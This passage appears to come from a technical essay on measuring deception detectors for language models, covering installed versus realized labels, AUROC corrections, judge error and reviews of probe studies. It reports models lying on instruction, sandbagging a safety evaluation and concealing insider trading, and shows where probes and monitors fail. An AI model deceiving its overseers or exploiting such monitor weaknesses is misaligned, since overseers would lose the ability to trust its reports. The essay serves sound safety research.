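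Inverse probability weighting, which Murray and Hernán used on the Coronary Drug Project, can correct for biased selection. *PUe* (2026) weights each known example by the inverse of its estimated probability of being selected, given its features. *PUe* also describes how these estimates can fail, coming out close to 1 for every known example and close to 0 for every other. An obvious trace would cause this failure in a model organism's data, because no silent organism transcript would resemble a control transcript and there would be nothing to reweight.

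## What each label does to a detector's measured performance

The choice of label affects a detector's measured performance as well as its training. We can isolate the effect on measured performance by scoring the same detector against each label.

### Two detectors scored against both labels

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 transcripts from an organism that misbehaves in 10% of them, and 1,000 from a control that never misbehaves. This gives 100 expressed transcripts, 900 silent ones and 1,000 clean ones.

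One detector responds to the behaviour. It flags 90% of the transcripts that contain the behaviour and 1% of the rest, which comes to 90 expressed, 9 silent and 10 clean transcripts. Another detector responds to signs of installation, perhaps a turn of phrase that the organism picked up in training. It flags 95% of the organism's transcripts, whether or not they contain the behaviour, and 1% of the control's, which comes to 95 expressed, 855 silent and 10 clean transcripts.

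| Detector | Scored against | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Realized behaviour (D) | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| Behaviour | Installed condition (Z) | 9.9% | 1% | 91% |
| Installation | Installed condition (Z) | 95% | 1% | 99% |
| Installation | Realized behaviour (D) | 95% | 46% | 9.9% |

The behaviour detector misses nine tenths of the positives when scored against Z, but 891 of the 901 organism transcripts it leaves unflagged do not contain the behaviour. The installation detector scores very well against Z, but if an operator used it to block misbehaviour, nine out of ten alarms would be false.

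Scoring against D does not fully reveal the installation detector's flaw either, which is that it flags the organism's expressed and silent transcripts equally often. If a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0, the AUROC is (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate)/2, which gives 0.75 against D, well above chance. The detector gains the extra 0.25 by not flagging the control transcripts, which make up about half of the negatives. Adding another 8,000 control transcripts would raise the AUROC to 0.93. Scoring the detector on the organism's transcripts alone avoids this problem and gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

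### The AUROC identity

When a detector responds only to behaviour, a simple formula connects its two AUROCs. A detector responds only to behaviour if, among transcripts that contain the behaviour, its scores have the same distribution whichever model wrote them, and the same is true among transcripts that don't contain it. This condition is the exclusion restriction applied to scores.

Let A be the detector's AUROC against D. To find its AUROC against Z, we draw one transcript at random from the organism and one from the control, and ask how often the organism's has the higher score. There are four cases:

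| Which transcript contains the behaviour | Probability of this case | Chance that the organism's scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Only the organism's | p1(1 − p0) | A |
| Only the control's | (1 − p1)p0 | 1 − A |
| Both | p1p0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | (1 − p1)(1 − p0) | 0.5 |

We count ties as half. Multiplying across each row, adding the results and subtracting 0.5 gives

AUROC against Z − 0.5 = (p1 − p0) × (AUROC against D − 0.5)

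*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved this result for any two sets of examples that are mixtures of the same positives and negatives. The multiplier is 1 − α − β, where α is the share of negatives in the set labelled positive and β is the share of positives in the set labelled negative. For an organism and its control, α = 1 − p1 and β = p0.

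The identity means that if two detectors both respond only to behaviour, the one with the higher AUROC against D also has the higher AUROC against Z, so a researcher could choose between them without a judge. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error, the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, has the same property. They also give evidence that AUROC and balanced error are essentially the only common measures with this property. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, does not have it. In the table above, switching to Z raised the behaviour detector's precision from 83% to 91%, while its true-positive rate fell sharply.

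The ranking of the two detectors can reverse when one of them responds to installation. Against Z, the installation detector scores 0.97 and the behaviour detector 0.54, but against D they score 0.75 and 0.945. In later work on label errors that vary between examples, Menon and colleagues find that the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the noisy labels need not have the lowest balanced error on the true labels.

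### Inverting the identity

Rearranging the identity gives an estimate of the AUROC against D from the AUROC against Z:

AUROC against D = 0.5 + (AUROC against Z − 0.5)/(p1 − p0)

A detector whose AUROC against Z is 0.549, barely above chance, can still be nearly perfect against D. If p1 is 0.1 and p0 is zero, its AUROC against D is 0.5 + 0.049/0.1 = 0.99.

This is the complier ratio from clinical trials. Let each transcript's outcome Y be the share of control transcripts that it outscores. The average of Y is 0.5 for control transcripts and equals the AUROC against Z for the organism's transcripts. The difference between these averages is the intention-to-treat effect of installation on Y, and the inversion divides this effect by p1 − p0.

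In *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) tested the inversion on twelve datasets with known labels. They hid those labels, scored classifiers on contaminated sets, and tried to recover the true AUROC. The uncorrected scores were consistently too low. The inversion recovered the true values well when it used the correct share of positives in each set, but less well when the estimated difference between the shares was wrong.

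This error has an especially large effect when an organism rarely misbehaves, because p1 − p0 is then small. If the researcher in our example estimated p1 as 0.08 instead of 0.1, the corrected AUROC would be 1.11 instead of 0.99.

Dividing by 0.1 also multiplies the standard error by ten. With 1,000 transcripts from each model, the AUROC against Z has a standard error of about 0.013, so the corrected value has one of about 0.13. The 95% interval around 0.99 runs from 0.74 to 1.24. Reducing the corrected value's standard error to 0.01 would take roughly 160,000 transcripts from each model. If an accurate judge labelled the original 2,000 transcripts, the researcher could calculate the AUROC against D directly, with a standard error below 0.01. The inversion is therefore a poor substitute for reading the transcripts, but it is a useful check on what a detector has learned.

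### Corrected values above 1

No real AUROC can exceed 1, so a corrected value well above 1 means that something has gone wrong. One possible cause is an installation trace. Suppose that p0 is zero and that a silent transcript outscores a control transcript with probability 0.5 + t, where t would be zero without a trace. If A is now the AUROC for expressed transcripts against control transcripts, the corrected value is

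A + t(1 − p1)/p1

At p1 = 0.1, the formula multiplies t by nine. A detector with A = 0.9 and a slight sensitivity to the trace (t = 0.05) would get a corrected AUROC of 1.35, and the installation detector would get 5.2. The multiplier is the ratio of never-takers to compliers, which also inflated the complier effect in the vitamin A trial when assignment directly affected never-takers.

A detector that responds only to behaviour can't have an uncorrected AUROC against Z above 0.5 + (p1 − p0)/2. This limit is 0.55 in our example, about 0.54 for the Italian-food organism that Szablewski and colleagues trained, and 0.785 for their submarine organism. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 for identifying the Italian-food organism from single transcripts would have to be using something besides recommendations of Italian food.

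A score slightly over the ceiling could be due to chance. With 1,000 transcripts from each model, sampling error alone would seldom push a perfect behaviour detector above about 0.575. Underestimating p1 − p0 can also raise the corrected value above 1. Jain and colleagues replaced corrected AUROCs above 1 with 1, which is reasonable when only estimation error could have produced them, but doing this for a model organism would remove the evidence of a trace.

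A corrected AUROC below 1 doesn't rule out a trace. If A is 0.7 and t is 0.02, the corrected AUROC is 0.88, which looks like the score of a fairly good behaviour detector. A more direct check is whether the detector can tell silent transcripts from clean ones on prompts where neither model misbehaves, but this requires a judge, as do the estimates of p1 and p0.

### The judge as an imperfect test

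Doctors have the same difficulty when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They compare it with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease, but the reference standard is sometimes wrong too. Walter and Irwig remark that treating a senior clinician's diagnosis as always correct, though tempting, biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

Suppose the judge recognizes the behaviour in 90% of the transcripts that contain it and wrongly reports it in 2% of the others. The judge is then right about 97.6% of our 2,000 transcripts. But only 90 of the 128 it marks as positive contain the behaviour. The other 38 are false positives from the 1,900 transcripts without it. If the judge and the behaviour detector make their mistakes independently, the detector flags about 81 of the 128. Its measured true-positive rate is therefore 64%, although the real rate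 is 90%, and its measured false-positive rate is 1.5% instead of 1%.

When a behaviour is rare, the judge's false positives cause most of the error in a detector's measured performance. The AUROC identity also shows this if we substitute the judge's verdict for Z. The behaviour is present in 70.3% of the transcripts the judge calls positive and 0.5% of those it calls negative, a difference of 0.698. An AUROC of 0.99 would therefore be measured as 0.84.

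Judge errors also distort the expression rates. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) shows that the frequency of positive test results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Our judge would report the behaviour in 10.8% of the organism's transcripts and 2% of the control's, so p1 − p0 would appear to be 0.088 instead of 0.1. Using this figure to invert an AUROC of 0.549 gives 1.06, even though there is no trace. If the researcher knows the judge's error rates, the correction for each model is

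expression rate = (judged rate − judge's false-positive rate)/(judge's true-positive rate − judge's false-positive rate)

For the organism, this is (0.108 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) = 0.1, as it should be.

A similar correction exists for the detector's own error rates. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in people with HIV. The reference standard was a biopsy, which detected only 74% of cases in earlier research. The correction raised the cell test's estimated detection rate from 65% of cases to 89%.

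In simulations, the correction was accurate when the two tests' errors were independent, but it could give impossible answers when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found such answers in real data on tooth decay. About 6% of the 407 teeth had decay reaching the dentine, and the corrected true-positive rates of two fluorescence devices were 104% and 109%. Our pooled transcripts have a rate of 5%, which is also below 10%.

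### Estimating both sets of errors at once

The correction requires the judge's error rates. If they are unknown, it may still be possible to estimate them from the disagreements between the judge and the detector. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this with two tests and two populations that have different rates of disease. The six unknowns are the false-positive and false-negative rates of each test and the rate of disease in each population. The two test results divide each population into four groups, which gives three independent proportions per population. The six proportions from both populations are exactly enough to solve for the unknowns.

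Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. In an earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

The judge and the detector could serve as the two tests, and the organism and the control as the two populations. But the method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, and an installation trace breaks this assumption. Suppose we apply the method to the installation detector and a judge who makes no mistakes. It estimates that the "disease" is present in all of the organism's transcripts and none of the control's, that the detector catches 95% of cases, and that the judge misses 90%. These estimates fit the data perfectly, but they describe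 installation, which explains the two sets of results better than the behaviour we want to measure. The method estimates six unknowns from only six proportions, so the data can't reveal the mistake.

### Errors that the judge and detector share

Hui and Walter also assume that the two tests make their mistakes independently, which they consider reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A judge and a detector may not meet this assumption, because they may both read the same text or the detector may have learned from the judge's labels.

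Suppose the judge's 38 false positives are answers that mention lasagne only to count its calories. A detector trained on this judge's labels flags 34 of them and otherwise performs like the behaviour detector.

| Detector | Real true-positive rate | Measured true-positive rate | Real false-positive rate | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the judge's | 90% | 64% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
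| Errors shared with the judge | 90% | 90% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The detector that copies the judge's mistakes is the worse of the two but appears far better. Correcting for judge error exaggerates its apparent advantage further, raising its true-positive rate to 127%. An impossible value is again a hint that something is wrong, but not proof, because such values can also arise when the errors are independent, as Umemneku Chikere and colleagues point out.

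*AgentDecept* trained and tested its probes on labels from the same judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which read the agents' transcripts. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. This shows that the probe predicts the judge's verdicts well, but it can't show how often the probe and the judge are both wrong about the same transcript. *AgentDecept* uses three separate votes on each transcript, which should reduce random mistakes but not ones that the judge makes every time. Human readers could find those by checking a random sample.

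Rereading only the transcripts on which the judge and the detector disagree would save effort, but medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, reports that statisticians typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. In the lasagne example, the reader would never see the 34 answers that both had misclassified. Even if the reader made no mistakes, the detector's measured false-positive rate would be 1.0% instead of the real 2.8%.

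### Choosing which transcripts to judge

Reading every transcript takes a lot of work, so researchers may send the judge mostly those that the detector has flagged. Suppose a judge who makes no mistakes reads all 109 transcripts flagged by the behaviour detector but only a random 5% of the 1,891 others. The detector missed 10 expressed transcripts, and the judge will read an average of 0.5 of them. If the researcher ignores the unread transcripts, the detector's true-positive rate will seem to be about 99% and its false-positive rate about 17%.

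Begg and Greenes published a correction for this verification bias in 1983. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that the correction uses the verified cases to estimate what the unverified ones contain, separately for positive and negative test results. In our example, each unflagged transcript that the judge reads represents about 20 unflagged transcripts. The correction is valid only if the detector's result alone determines the chance that the judge reads a transcript, so it fails if someone also picks out unflagged transcripts because they look suspicious.

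The correction is unbiased here but very unstable. About 60% of the time, the judge's sample of unflagged transcripts will contain no misses, and the corrected true-positive rate will be 100%. If the sample contains one miss, the rate will be 82%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same weakness in simulated screening data. As they varied the number of observed misses from zero to four, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. To learn how much a detector misses, a researcher needs the judge to read many unflagged transcripts.

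Using a cheaper judge for the unflagged transcripts creates another bias, because the two judges may use different criteria for a positive. de Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether patients who could fully extend an injured elbow could safely go without an X-ray. Doctors planned X-rays for patients who failed the test and follow-up telephone calls for those who passed, but 181 patients who passed had X-rays anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to estimate what X-rays would have shown for all patients, the share of passes that were correct fell below the study's 97% target. They recommend reporting a test's accuracy separately for each reference standard. The same advice applies if people read the flagged transcripts and a language model reads the rest.

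### From transcripts to whole models

A decision about release requires a verdict on the whole model. If the model shows a behaviour at rate p, and each transcript is independent of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in n transcripts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/p:

| Expression rate | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
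| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Seeing the behaviour once is enough to identify an organism only if ordinary models never show it. Identifying the Italian-food organism this way would take 28 transcripts, but the untrained model would have a 55% chance of also recommending Italian food at least once in that many. Requiring seven or more Italian recommendations in 100 transcripts works better, because it would identify the organism 90% of the time and wrongly flag the untrained model about 2% of the time.

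A detector's false alarms accumulate in the same way. If its false-positive rate is 1%, a rule that classifies any model with at least one flagged transcript as an organism would misclassify 25% of controls after 29 transcripts and 95% after 300. With the behaviour detector from our first example, a rule requiring at least four flags in 100 transcripts would catch 99% of organisms that misbehave 10% of the time and misclassify about 2% of controls. The same detector had a true-positive rate of only 9.9% against Z, so a detector can score poorly on single transcripts and still do very well on whole models.

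The opposite mistake is to copy a model's label onto its transcripts. Our organism has the behaviour, because a model only needs to show it sometimes. But if a researcher labels all 1,000 of its transcripts positive and treats that label as a description of their content, 900 of the labels are wrong. At an expression rate of 1%, the model's label would still be right, but 990 of the transcript labels would be wrong.

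A detector's error rate per turn doesn't carry over to whole transcripts. *AgentDecept* set the threshold for its false-claims probe so that it would flag 1% of neutral turns, and at that threshold the probe detected 18.9% of the deceptive transcripts. The transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a neutral transcript of that length would have a 15% chance of containing at least one. The chance would be lower if false alarms cluster in a few transcripts. A table that puts "18.9%" next to "1%" therefore compares a rate per transcript with a rate per turn.

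Collecting more transcripts doesn't make up for having few models. With one organism and one control, any accidental difference between them could let a detector separate their transcripts perfectly. To learn how often a detector classifies new models correctly, a researcher has to test it on many models. If a detector correctly classified nine out of ten organisms, the 95% interval for its true-positive rate would be roughly 60% to 98%, whether the researcher had collected 100 transcripts from each organism or 100,000.

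### What to report

Medicine has a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, called STARD. As Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain, readers need enough detail about a study's design and conduct to judge whether its results are biased. For a detector tested on model organisms, that detail should include:

- The detector's scores against both Z and D, with the score against D also calculated within the organism alone.
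- The expression rates p1 and p0, and the prompts and controls that produced them.
- The judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, which someone should measure separately on organism and control transcripts.
- How the researchers chose the transcripts that the judge read, and whether the detector learned from the same judge.
- Whether each score refers to turns, transcripts or models, and how many of each there were.

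Checking 200 transcripts by hand gives only a rough estimate of the judge's false-positive rate. If human readers examine 200 transcripts without the behaviour and find that the judge was wrong about four, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%. Among 1,900 such transcripts, that range would mean between 15 and 96 false positives, compared with only 100 transcripts that contain the behaviour.

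Researchers should also report how often the judge gave no verdict. *AgentDecept* reports a deception rate of 1.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, based on seven deceptive transcripts out of 405 with a decisive verdict. Another 72 attempts had no decisive verdict. If all of them were deceptive, which is unlikely, the rate would be 16.6%. Readers can calculate this upper limit only because the benchmark publishes the number of decisive verdicts.

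The installed condition can also fail to reach the model. The benchmark puts pressure on agents through events such as a notice from someone in authority. When the researchers scheduled the notice for turn 15, only 9 of 24 Gemini 3.8 Flash runs lasted long enough to receive it. Six runs were deceptive, and four of those never received the notice. Researchers then must choose between an intention-to-treat rate, based on all 24 runs, and a per-protocol rate, based on the nine that received the notice.

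With both scores and the expression rates, readers can apply the AUROC identity. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.97 against D and 0.93 against Z, with p1 = 0.30 and p0 = 0.02. If the detector responded only to behaviour, its AUROC against Z would be 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.47, or about 0.63. The remaining 0.30 of the measured 0.93 must come from something else that distinguishes the organism from the control.

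## Experiments in which models are told to misbehave

Instructed models are convenient for checking the derivations above, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the instruction and count how often the model follows it.

### A probe trained on instructions and tested on conduct

Bajwa and Poesio took their instruction pairs from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to tell whether the model had received the honest or the dishonest instruction, so the label is the installed condition, Z. In a passage that Jayabahu quotes, they say that the responses, which are true facts, "are not written by the model and contain no actual deception".

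In the test data, by contrast, the model writes its own responses, and the label depends on what it did. In one scenario it conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999.

This is the best evidence in favour of training on instructions. The probe learned only from the trace left by an instruction to be dishonest, yet it ranked real deception well, so that trace must have something in common with the activations of a model that is deceiving someone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that the match was imperfect, because the probe responded partly to whether a scenario had anything to do with deception. The choice of negatives also affected how the methods compared. Bajwa and Poesio reported that logistic regression was best at separating deceptive responses from unrelated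 transcripts, but that the methods performed about equally when the negatives were honest responses.

In the work's best-known result, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe scores each token, and a response's score is the average over its tokens. The threshold should therefore have been the 99th percentile of the ordinary responses' averages, but the code pooled the tokens from all those responses and took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, the true-positive rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

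The detection rate fell, so the original threshold must have been too low. Short replies are one possible cause. Suppose 98 of 100 ordinary replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, while the other two have five tokens each and high scores. Those two are 2% of the replies but only 0.05% of the tokens, so a threshold based on pooled tokens can lie below both of their scores.

Cooney and colleagues give a corrected rate only for the role-playing set. The error does not affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly alter how much deception the probe caught.

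### How often the instruction and the lie agree

A probe trained on instructions can detect lies only to the extent that the two go together. Jayabahu derives how often they do. Suppose a researcher gives a model each prompt twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. Let d_honest and d_deceptive be the rates at which the model lies under each. Under the honest instruction, the label "told to lie" agrees with the label "lied" whenever the model tells the truth, which happens at a rate of 1 − d_honest. Under the deceptive instruction, the labels agree whenever the model lies. Each instruction supplies half of the trials, so

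agreement rate = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

The two lying rates are the expression rates p0 and p1, so the agreement rate is (1 + p1 − p0)/2, which is one minus the share of transcripts in conflict that we calculated for the Italian-food organism. The formula holds when every answer is either a lie or not, both instructions are equally common, and the deceptive instruction calls for a lie on every trial counted. In Jayabahu's game, where a model reports a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, only the rival trials meet the last condition.

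Jayabahu measured both lying rates for several models and instructions. The "hint" only asks the model to consider whether revealing the bit is wise.

| Model and instruction | Lies when told to be honest | Lies when told to deceive | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, standard | 0% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, standard | 0% | 100% | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, softened | 0% | 89.0% | 0.945 |
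| Gemma 2 9B, five wordings combined | 12.1% | 85.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 11.8% | 68.8% | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, hint | 0% | 55.3% | 0.776 |
| Gemma 2 9B, hint | 0% | 3.8% | 0.519 |

The measured agreement matches the formula in every case because the formula is simple arithmetic. The table also shows how widely agreement can vary for the same model. The two labels can agree every time or only slightly more than half the time, depending on how firmly the prompt asks for a lie.

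The agreement rate equals the ceiling that the AUROC identity sets for a detector that responds only to behaviour. A perfect lie detector would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.785 against the standard instruction in Llama and 0.519 against the hint in Gemma.

When the agreement rate is 1, no test on the same data can show which label a probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with another pair of labels, the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes. The two are identical when the model talks to an ally and opposite when it talks to a rival. In Gemma 2 9B, instructed to deceive rivals, a probe trained on ally trials to find the true bit had an AUROC of 0.015 on rival trials, because it ranked them almost perfectly by the prescribed answer. Information about the true bit was still present when the model lied, since a probe trained on both kinds of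 trial found it with an AUROC of 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels.

Changing the wording of the instruction can cause the same confusion. Jayabahu tried 14 variants on Llama 3.1 8B and trained a new probe for each, again using only ally trials. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on one reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across the same variants. For one variant, the new probe and the reference probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986.

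### How many trials it takes to tell the labels apart

Only trials on which the labels disagree can show which one a detector follows. If a usable test needs at least 25 of them, the researcher must collect at least

25 / (1 − agreement rate)

trials. That is 100 trials at an agreement rate of 0.75, 500 at 0.95 and 2,500 at 0.99. At an agreement rate of 1, no number is enough.

A researcher who wants to compare obedient and disobedient responses to the deceptive instruction needs the disobedience rate for that instruction alone, because the overall agreement rate also counts lies told under the honest instruction. With five wordings of each instruction, Qwen 2.5 14B obeyed the deceptive instruction on all 1,490 trials, leaving no disobedient responses to compare. Its overall agreement rate was 0.985, and every disagreement came from the honest instruction. If the trials were independent,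 this result would be compatible with a true disobedience rate of up to about 0.2% under the deceptive instruction. At that rate, collecting 25 truthful answers would take about 12,500 trials under that instruction, whereas the overall agreement rate suggests that about 1,700 trials would be enough.

The rule is only a first screen, since 25 disagreements may still be too few for a precise AUROC. It also counts against organisms that misbehave reliably, because they give a researcher almost no way to check what a detector has learned from them. A weaker instruction, which the model sometimes ignores, is better for that purpose.

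### Reading an instruction when nobody has lied

Jayabahu also rebuilt the Apollo design inside the game, inserting replies that didn't mention the bit's value, so the data contained no lies. Probes trained on these replies still identified the deceptive instruction with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000. This is the p = 0 case in the derivation above, where the probe learns only the trace.

Those scores are inflated because every test example came from a game that also supplied training examples. When Jayabahu held out whole games and wordings together, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 depending on the layer. The stricter test also left fewer examples (1,260 instead of 2,100) and fewer wordings (three instead of five) for training, which may have contributed to the drop.

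The probes may still have recognized something more general than a familiar phrase. In a separate test on the model's own answers, Jayabahu trained probes on four wordings of the instructions and tested them on the fifth. At two of the deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC was at least 0.974 for every wording. At layer 8, it was only 0.404 for the one wording that avoided contrasts such as "correct" and "wrong". The probes seem to rely on vocabulary early in the network and, in later layers, on whatever the different ways of asking for a lie have in common.

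To test whether that common element tracks actual lying, Jayabahu looked only at trials with the deceptive instruction, where a probe that detects only the instruction should have an AUROC of 0.5. The held-out trials included 238 in which the model lied as told and 52 in which it told the truth. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.705 at layer 8, 0.689 at layer 24 and 0.365 at the final layer. Only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 trials of each kind, and at the final layer the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other. A probe whose ranking of lies and truths reverses with the prompt's wording can't serve as a lie detector, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that it tracks lying at any layer.

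The probe results come from a single game with one-token answers. In longer answers, deception can consist of an omission or a misleading emphasis, and the agreement formula doesn't apply when an answer is neither clearly a lie nor clearly honest. The system prompt also states the secret bit, so a probe that finds the bit may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. When Jayabahu made two instructed models work out the bit by comparing two quantities, probes could still find it, but the models lied to rivals on only 55% and 64% of trials. Jayabahu did not use Apollo's data and does not claim that aliasing explains any published probe failure. The formula is safe to use elsewhere and requires only two lying rates, but according to Jayabahu, none of the four most closely related published studies reports both.

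### Intent or wording

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* is more favourable to instruction pairs, arguing that they capture a model's intent to deceive because the probe must rely on how the instruction has changed the model's internal state. The same fact follows both instructions, and the probe doesn't see the last five tokens, which would determine whether the sentence is true or false.

The design rules out the possibility that the probe is simply detecting whether a sentence is false. If a share f of the facts are false, they are equally false under both instructions, so both lying rates equal f and the agreement between instruction and falsehood is exactly one half. The probe could still be detecting any other effect of the instruction, including intent, the adoption of a role, or the mere presence of deception as a topic.

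The main experiment trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, facts, layer and choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* concludes that different kinds of deception need different probes. A probe trained with the standard instruction pair had an AUROC of only 0.374 on one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Training with a pair about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Averaged over ten test sets, the AUROC was 0.689 with the standard pair, 0.721 with the best single alternative, and 0.797 when the best pair was chosen for each set.

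The last figure is too optimistic as a forecast because it uses the test results to choose the best performer, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* presents it as an upper limit. We would also expect the variance result if probes mostly learned the trace, since a new instruction leaves a new trace. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instruction pairs on a separate collection of prompted lies from 31 models. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 in Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in Qwen 3.5 27B. Instruction wording clearly matters a great deal, but nobody has shown how to choose good wording in advance for an unfamiliar kind of deception.

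A stricter test keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked three models factual questions, sometimes as a helpful assistant and sometimes as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered wrongly. The prompt therefore predicts perfectly whether an answer is true, and the agreement rate is 1. On these data, the Goldowsky-Dill probe separated true from false answers in Llama 3.3 70B with an AUROC of 0.862.

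Next they placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that a probe could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart. The AUROC fell to 0.438. It barely changed (0.906 to 0.901) for another probe, which Cundy and Gleave had trained in earlier work on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts. Because the prompts were the same, that probe could not have learned to detect the prompt instead of the reply.

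A true answer inserted after the flat-earther's prompt is also one the model would probably not have written, and it disobeys the instruction to play the part. von Klinski and colleagues tested the effect of obedience separately. They asked simple questions such as "What is 7+6?" and required an answer in square brackets, then gave the probe a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest than the disobedient right one. Nearly every other probe they tested also scored below chance. A new probe, whose training data included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, scored 1.000 on this test and 0.976 on the one with the fixed prompt. Training on trials in which the candidate labels disagree also worked in Jayabahu's game.

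A detector of intent should not have scored 0.862 in the first comparison, because the false answers there came from a character who sincerely believes that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count his answers as lies only because they contradict what the default assistant would say. The score weakens a possible defence of the older probe, that a detector of intent should perhaps ignore this character because he isn't lying.

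### Replacing the instruction label with a judge's verdict

If a probe trained on instruction labels learns about the prompt, one trained on labels based on conduct should be better at recognizing deception in general. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) offers a partial test, using two kinds of scenario with Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed scenarios, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive, and that instruction determined the label. In the spontaneous scenarios, the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether each response was deceptive.

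| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.893 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception lost almost no performance when tested on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception transferred clearly worse to spontaneous deception. The gap widened when the probes had to classify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed examples recognized 99.5% of honest spontaneous responses but only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions. Even so, instructed and spontaneous deception have something in common, since the directions learned from them had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions.

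Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, which force a probe to learn something more general, or that the judge's noisier labels may have stopped the probe from relying on features of the setting. The judge did make mistakes, agreeing with Luikham's own verdicts on 85% of a sample for fabrication and 82% for omission, but random errors don't normally improve a classifier. A likelier explanation is that honest and deceptive responses in the spontaneous data both follow prompts that tempt the model, so a probe can't use the temptation to separate them. In the instructed data, the instruction separates them perfectly. The spontaneous comparison resembles realized labels within an organism, while the instructed one resembles installed labels.

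The near-perfect score on instructed data also needs caution, because those test labels record the instruction. A probe that responded only to deception could reach 0.999 only if p1 − p0 were at least 0.998. In a related experiment, the judge's average score for instructed omissions was 80 out of 100. An average score is not an expression rate, but this one is consistent with some responses not being deceptive. If some were not, the probe trained on spontaneous deception may also have responded partly to the instruction.

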